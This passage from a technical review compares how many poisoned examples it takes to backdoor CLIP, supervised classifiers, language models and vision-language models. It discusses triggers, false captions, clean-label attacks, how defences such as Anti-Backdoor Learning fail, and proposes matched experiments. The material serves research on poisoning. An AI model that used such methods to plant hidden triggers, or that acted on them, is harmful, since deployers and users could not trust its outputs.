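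Image-only methods such as SimCLR use nearly the same loss as CLIP, but many attacks on them failed at a poisoning rate of 1%, a hundred times the rate that worked for CLIP's patch backdoor. On CIFAR-10, 1% is 500 poisoned examples, which is also more than the 300 used against CLIP. A contrastive loss alone evidently does not make a model this easy to poison, and the obvious difference is that CLIP's attacker can write false captions. Dai and colleagues left attacks on CLIP out of their comparison for this reason. They consider false captions analogous to false labels in supervised learning, and think attacks that use them are easier than attacks limited to images.

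### Why the features mix in one case and separate in the other

Li and colleagues also measured where the poisoned images end up in the feature space. They built a pool of 800 clean images from each class and 800 poisoned ones. Then they took clean test images of the target class, found their nearest neighbours in the pool, and calculated the share of neighbours that were poisoned, which they call the entanglement ratio.

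In the supervised models, poisoned images were about as rare among the neighbours as images of unrelated classes, even though the models assigned them to the target class. They were much more common in the contrastive models. For MoCo on CIFAR-100, they made up about 31% of the neighbours, roughly the same share as clean images of the target class.

The supervised loss only requires the network to give poisoned and clean trucks the same label. The network can do this by recognising the trigger in some images and the truck in others, without placing the two groups near each other. An image-only contrastive model has no label to connect them, so the trigger becomes associated with trucks only if its features mix with truck features.

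Dai and colleagues show how this mixing comes about. They treat the features of a truck image x with a trigger r as a weighted sum:

$$f(x\oplus r) \approx (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,f(r)$$

Here α is the weight of the trigger. Training increases the similarity between two altered copies of this image. Multiplying out that similarity gives one term for the truck with itself, one for the trigger with itself, and a cross term:

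$$\alpha(1-\alpha)\big[f(x)\cdot f(r^+) + f(r)\cdot f(x^+)\big]$$

where the plus sign marks the second copy. Only the cross term links the trigger to the truck. Its weight, α(1 − α), is largest when the two contribute equally. It is 0.25 at an α of 0.5 and only 0.09 at 0.1 or 0.9, so a trigger that is too strong should fail much as a weak one does.

An experiment by Li and colleagues fits this prediction. As they made the spectral trigger stronger, the success rate of the contrastive attacks rose to 100% and then fell quickly. The entanglement ratio followed a similar curve. In the supervised model, the success rate rose to about 100% and stayed there.

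CLIP trained on false captions behaves more like the supervised case, since its triggered images form their own cluster. A false banana caption works like a label, so the image encoder can match it by recognising the trigger, without needing any features of a banana.

If that is right, true captions should bring the triggered images closer to the clean ones, but the evidence for CLIP is mixed. On the ViT-B/16 encoder, the outlier score ranked a poisoned image above a clean one 71% of the time when the captions were true, compared with 96% for the patch with false captions. However, the attack with true captions mostly failed on that encoder. It worked on the ResNet-50, where the score still ranked the poisoned image higher 97% of the time.

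### One pass or several epochs

Yang and colleagues also claim that a single pass over the poisoned pairs can be enough to poison CLIP, while a supervised model has to train on poisoned data for several epochs. They cite two papers for the supervised half of the claim. One is about support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that is not a neural network. The other is about backdoors with true labels, so the comparison is again between false captions and true labels.

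The loss curves in Li and colleagues' paper suggest the opposite. In the supervised models, the loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and for some triggers it dropped to nearly zero within the first few epochs. In the image-only contrastive models, it fell gradually and at about the same rate on both.

A defence called Anti-Backdoor Learning relies on this early drop and flags the training examples with the lowest loss. When Li and colleagues used it to flag 1% of the CIFAR-10 data, it caught 92.8% of the poisoned images with a supervised model and 2.4% with a contrastive one. Huang and colleagues tried the same defence on CLIP. For the patch backdoor on a ResNet-50, it ranked a poisoned pair as more suspicious than a clean one only 28% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They suggest that the loss in contrastive training is noisy because each pair is compared with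 different random negatives in every batch.

Neither side's evidence proves that a backdoor works on new images. One side measured a low training loss. Yang and colleagues found that, after a single pass, poisoned images were as similar to their captions as clean images were to theirs.

An epoch is also a poor unit for comparing supervised and contrastive training. One pass through CC3M covers 3 million examples, as many as 60 passes through CIFAR-10, so a supervised network may finish several epochs with far less training than CLIP gets in one. But at a poison rate of 1%, each epoch on CIFAR-10 includes 500 poisoned images, while a pass through CC3M at 0.01% includes only 300. A supervised model might need fewer training steps but more exposures to poisoned examples. The published curves don't show which model learns a false example faster.

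### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have trained both a supervised classifier and a CLIP model from scratch on the same images with the same poison. *CleanCLIP* uses supervised training only to repair a CLIP model that already has a backdoor. Training the model's image encoder further on 50,000 correctly labelled ImageNet images, 50 from each class, broke the link between the trigger and the target class. Because all the labels were correct, the test does not measure how easily a supervised model learns from incorrect ones.

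A matched experiment could use images whose captions each name one of a fixed set of classes. One model would train on the images and captions with CLIP's loss. Another, with the same image encoder, would train as a classifier on the class names taken from those captions. Both would get the same poisoned images equally often, with false basketball captions for the first model and the false label "basketball" for the second. The researchers would start with one poisoned example and add more until each attack succeeded half the time.

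A third model could use the contrastive loss with one fixed sentence per class, counting identical sentences in a batch as matches. Comparing it with the classifier would show the effect of the loss, and comparing it with ordinary CLIP would show the effect of free text. Repeating all three with true labels and captions would measure how much false ones help the attacker. Every image encoder would also need testing with the same linear probe, since otherwise a difference between zero-shot classification and a trained classifier could be mistaken for a difference between the losses.

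## Comparison with next-token prediction

Many newer models also learn from images and text collected from the web, but they learn to write the text rather than match it to the image. A captioning model describes a picture in words, and a vision-language model such as LLaVA also answers questions about it. Both are trained to predict the next token, as ordinary language models are. If contrastive matching makes CLIP unusually easy to poison, the same false captions should do less harm to a model that learns to write them.

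### A false caption, one word at a time

Suppose an image x comes with a caption of T words, $w_1$ to $w_T$. (Real models split text into word pieces called tokens, but whole words are easier to follow.) At each step the model sees the image and the caption's earlier words, and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss adds up the errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid x, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

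*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on vision-language models, uses the same loss with the user's question added to the preceding text.

In this example, the dog photo has the caption "a photo of a kid playing with a basketball", and the model already recognises dogs and writes fair English. The probabilities in the table are illustrative.

| Words | Probability of each word | Loss | Share of the loss |
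|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a | 50%, 30%, 98%, 70% | 2.3 | 16% |
| kid | 1% | 4.6 | 32% |
| playing with a | 10%, 50%, 60% | 3.5 | 25% |
| basketball | 2% | 3.9 | 27% |

Spreading the error over a sentence should not make poisoning much harder, even though only about a quarter of the loss comes from the word the attacker cares about. For each word, the gradient on the scores before the softmax has the same form as in CLIP, the prediction minus the target. Training therefore raises the score for "basketball" with a gradient of size 0.98, out of a maximum of 1, and the other words do not reduce it. Some training programs average the loss over the words, which would divide this gradient by nine, but they do the same to the gradient for "dog" in a clean caption.

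The lack of in-batch negatives shouldn't protect the model either. Training doesn't push other captions away, but at each step it raises the score of the caption's next word relative to the rest of the vocabulary, which always includes "dog". When the model predicts "dog" after "a photo of a" but the caption has "kid", training lowers the score of "dog" there. The same happens in an ordinary classifier. Even in CLIP, the negatives at most roughly doubled the effect of pulling the image and its caption together.

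A better reason to expect some protection is that the model can learn the false caption without using the photo. The log-probability of a word splits into two parts:

$$\log p(w_t\mid x, w_{<t}) = \log p(w_t\mid w_{<t}) + \log\frac{p(w_t\mid x, w_{<t})}{p(w_t\mid w_{<t})}$$

where $w_{<t}$ stands for the earlier words. Only the second part depends on the image. The model can reduce its error on "basketball" by making the word more likely after "a kid playing with a", whatever the picture shows. Contrastive training offers no such shortcut. Every caption in a batch is right for one image and wrong for all the others, so learning that a caption is common doesn't lower the loss.

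How much this helps the defender should depend on where the concept comes in the caption. In "basketball point guard attempts a dunk against sports team", one of the captions that Carlini and Terzis found, "basketball" is the first word, so the model can predict it only from the image. No experiment appears to have tested this by varying the concept's position.

For the attack to work, a next-token model must also produce the false concept later, in answer to a question. In zero-shot classification with CLIP, the user supplies a sentence about basketballs, and the model only has to rank it first. A vision-language model asked "What is in this picture?" has to generate "basketball" after words that never preceded it in the poisoned captions. A question such as "What breed is this dog?" even contains the correct concept. This mismatch between captions and questions should make poisoning harder,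 at least for a model that has seen the photo only with captions.

### 250 documents among billions of tokens

The best measurements of poisoning under the next-token objective come from models that learn from text alone. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in their data. These documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a long run of random tokens.

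The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for getting the best model from a given amount of compute, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. Models of the two smallest sizes also trained on half and on twice the usual amount of data.

The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the models' text with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model, and they counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack did not succeed with 100.

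The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had needed the same share of the data for both models, an attacker would have had to plant about 5,400 documents to poison the largest.

Larger models learn more from each example, which might have offset the larger amount of clean data they trained on. But the attack was also about equally effective on models of the same size trained on different amounts of data, so model size can't be the whole explanation, at least over the fourfold range of data that Souly and colleagues tested.

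They then tested a second behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. They continued training Pythia, an openly released model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original run. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples when they made up a larger part of each poisoned batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model has to take a certain number of training steps on poisoned data, and that putting the examples in fewer batches gives it fewer such steps. In contrastive training, poisoned pairs in the same batch also act as negatives for one another. But the Pythia result shows that concentrating poisoned examples in fewer batches can weaken an attack even without in-batch negatives,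 so a similar effect in CLIP would not prove that the negatives caused it.

The study is limited to gibberish and a change of language, which are easy to learn and measure, and the researchers leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poison. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Fine-tuning the Pythia model on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training, reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero.

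Later work has planted more complex behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies models that write shell commands, and follows backdoors from pretraining through several later training stages. Its tests with a rare string as the trigger used a poison rate of 0.1%, hundreds of times the rate in Souly and colleagues' largest model. Because those tests used only one rate, they can't show how few documents would have been enough.

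### Counts or rates

Carlini and Terzis had found something similar in CLIP four years earlier. The table compares their results with those for language models. In each row, the number of poisoned examples is constant or nearly constant, while the amount of clean data varies.

| Model and stage | Poisoned examples | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, from scratch | 300 pairs | 50,000 to 3 million pairs | about equally strong |
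| CLIP, from scratch | 75 pairs | 50,000 to 3 million pairs | weaker at 2 and 3 million |
| Language models, from scratch | 250 documents | 6 to 260 billion tokens | success throughout |
| Language models, from scratch | 100 documents | 6 to 260 billion tokens | no success |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned | 50 to 90 examples | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | over 80% success |

The number of poisoned examples predicts an attack's success far better than their share of the training data does. With 300 poisoned pairs in CLIP, varying the share by a factor of 60 had little effect. A likely reason is that clean data without the trigger doesn't contradict the false association, however much of it there is. Success would then depend on how much the poisoned examples change the weights. The fine-tuning tests on GPT-3.5-turbo fit this explanation, since raising the learning rate 16-fold cut the number of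 poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

But the counts are not exactly constant. The z-score for 300 pairs may already have been near its ceiling, and Carlini and Terzis say the attack weakened with 75 pairs because of a threshold, above which the dataset can grow without harming the attack. Souly and colleagues tested nothing between 100 and 250 documents, so the minimum could have doubled undetected from their smallest model to their largest. Even a doubling would be far less than the 22-fold increase that a fixed share implies. According to a formula they fitted to the GPT-3.5-turbo results, a hundredfold increase in data raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about five, though they warn that other formulas could fit as well.

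*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that adding clean examples to a fixed set of poisoned fine-tuning examples strengthened the backdoor, although a minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary. In one test on Qwen3-8B, the share of misaligned answers under a special prompt rose from 6.7% to 15.7%, while the share under the normal prompt stayed the same. Perhaps the clean examples teach the model when not to misbehave, and so tie the bad behaviour more closely to the special prompt. An account based on the poison rate alone can't explain why the attack grew stronger as that rate fell.

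The poison rate seems to matter more when the clean data covers the same subject as the poison. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained language models to favour one company over a rival without any trigger. At the higher of their fixed poison rates, the effect was about equally strong in models of very different sizes, even though the largest had trained on about 20 times as much poisoned text as the smallest. If only the amount of poisoned text mattered, the largest model should have had a stronger bias. The clean text presumably mentions both companies and competes with the poison. This may also explain why "person" was the hardest target in the attack on image search.

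The poisoning rate is the natural measure when the goal is general damage rather than planting one false association. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that a language model's perplexity on clean text rises roughly as a power of the share of corrupted tokens.

For a single photo or a trigger that appears nowhere else, the number of poisoned pairs is therefore a fairer measure than their share of the dataset. This makes it more plausible that a few hundred poisoned pairs could backdoor a CLIP model trained on 400 million, if training repeats them as often as it did with 3 million, but this is still an extrapolation from the smaller dataset.

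Even the number of poisoned examples, 250 documents for the language models and 300 pairs for CLIP, doesn't allow a direct comparison between the two objectives. CLIP trained on each pair 30 times, while the language models presumably trained on each document once. But each document provided hundreds of random tokens to learn from, and each pair provided only one caption. The attacks also had different goals, since one made language models write gibberish and the other made CLIP mistake a dog for a basketball.

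### Models that describe images

Captioning models are closer to CLIP because they also learn from image-text pairs. *Object-oriented backdoor attack against image captioning* (2024) showed that poisoned data alone can put a backdoor into one. In *Stealthy Targeted Backdoor Attacks against Image Captioning* (2024), the false caption differs from the true one only in the name of an object, so the model can learn the false association only from that name.

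For vision-language models, the evidence comes from fine-tuning, where the attacker poisons a fairly small set of examples used to teach an already trained model to answer questions. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao et al., 2024), an early example, fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 clean image descriptions and up to 200 poisoned ones. Its clean-label attack took accurately described pictures of Joe Biden and altered them slightly so that the image encoder represented them much like pictures of Donald Trump.

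With 50 poisoned examples, a rate of 1.4%, the model identified Trump as Biden in more than 95% of new pictures. The same number of poisoned examples made it mistake a check-engine light for a low-fuel light more than 80% of the time. With 30 examples, both attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time. The fine-tuning made only one pass through the data, about 28 steps, so the model saw each poisoned example only once.

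The image encoder was frozen during fine-tuning, which probably helped the attacker because the encoder couldn't learn to correct the resemblance. Shafahi and colleagues' classifier did correct it for the altered frog.

Xu and colleagues also asked each question in three wordings absent from the fine-tuning data, and the attacks still worked, so rewording is a weaker obstacle than the argument about mismatched questions suggests. But the model could already answer questions before the attack, which only had to make it confuse two things it had already learned. A model trained from scratch on captions would be a harder test of these attacks.

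*BackdoorVLM* covers more kinds of attack, most of which use false answers. The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 clean examples and about 200 poisoned ones (1%), again keeping the image encoder frozen. They planted behaviours such as a fixed refusal to answer and, closer to the attacks on CLIP, saying "banana" when the picture showed a car. The table gives success rates for LLaVA-1.5, including a second round with about 1,000 poisoned examples.

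| Trigger | Refusal, 1% | "Banana", 1% | Refusal, 5% | "Banana", 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise patch | 0.0% | 17.1% | 99.0% | 71.7% |
| Faint Hello Kitty overlay | 97.3% | 70.2% | 99.4% | 77.8% |
| Periodic pattern | 0.0% | 25.1% | 98.8% | 68.3% |
| Trigger word in the question | 100% | 73.0% | not reported | not reported |

At 1%, the patch backdoor had hardly formed. The model output "banana" for 17.1% of cars with the patch, but also for 11.2% of cars without it, so it had apparently begun to associate cars in general with "banana". Qwen2.5-VL gave much the same result for the patch. The Hello Kitty overlay worked less well on Qwen2.5-VL, producing "banana" 36.3% of the time.

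The patch may have failed on the next-token model at a poison rate of 1% mainly because it appeared too few times in training, rather than because the model is far more resistant. That rate is a hundred times the rate at which the patch worked on CLIP, but the 200 poisoned examples appeared only about 400 times in total over two epochs, while the 300 poisoned pairs in CLIP appeared 9,000 times. With 1,000 poisoned examples and about 2,000 appearances, the patch worked well on the next-token model. The benchmark also put the patch in random places, which had worked on CLIP only with enough poisoned pairs.

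Training the model to say "banana" in response to a trigger was harder than training it to refuse, even with a trigger word that produced a refusal every time. The refusal is always the same sentence, so once the model has written the first few words, it can predict the rest from them. To say "banana", the model has to put a new object into a sentence that otherwise answers the question. This fits the argument that an attack is harder when the model has to generate the concept, although success is also measured differently for the two behaviours.

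Other results support the idea that a model can learn to rely on the preceding text instead of the image. Some attacks in the benchmark put one trigger in the picture and another in the question. After training on both together, LLaVA-1.5 refused to answer 100% of the time when only the text trigger was present, and never when only the image trigger was. The same happened in all three two-trigger attacks tested on refusals. One of these blended a pattern into the picture, even though a blended pattern had worked well as the only trigger. The text already predicted the refusal, so the model had little left to learn from the image.

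The image encoder and the language model can each learn the false association alone. With a 5% poison rate and the patch trigger, the model output "banana" 41.4% of the time when only the image encoder was trained, and 64.0% when only the language model was trained. The attack that makes the model refuse succeeded more than 99% of the time in both cases. Either of CLIP's two encoders could likewise learn a false match alone.

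*BackdoorVLM* also tried Xu and colleagues' clean-label method on cars and bananas, where it never succeeded. The paper notes that the method was designed for similar concepts, such as two politicians or two warning lights.

Some published attacks on vision-language models assume that the attacker also changes the training. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, describes two, TrojVLM and VLOOD, which plant backdoors without the original training data. *BackdoorVLM* classes both as training-level attacks because they use specially designed losses. Their success is little evidence of what an outsider could do by posting false captions. Controlling the training also does not always help the attacker. One training-level attack made LLaVA-1.5 describe triggered pictures as the Mona Lisa 52.7% of the time, compared with 85.6% for ordinary training of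 the same image encoder on poisoned data.

### Both objectives on the same pairs

No published study appears to have trained a contrastive model and a captioning model from scratch on the same poisoned pairs, so there is no direct evidence that CLIP is easier to poison than a model that writes captions. The low poison rates that work against CLIP don't show this either, because Souly and colleagues' largest language models were vulnerable at a lower rate than the one used in the backdoor experiment on CLIP. There also seems to be no captioning result for the attack on CLIP that needs the fewest poisoned pairs, in which a single photo is given a handful of false captions.

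In theory, an attacker should need more poisoned pairs, both because a caption's earlier words help the model predict the later ones and because the caption doesn't match the user's question. Nobody has measured how many more, and neither factor would stop the model from learning an association that appears often enough.

A fair test would train a contrastive model and a captioning model with the same image encoder, the same images and the same false captions, repeated equally often. Researchers could then fit the same linear probe to both image encoders. They could also use the captioning model as a zero-shot classifier, by comparing the probabilities it assigns to "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a basketball" for each image. Finally, they could ask it open questions. If the attack failed only on the open questions, the protection would come from how people use the model, not from the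 loss.
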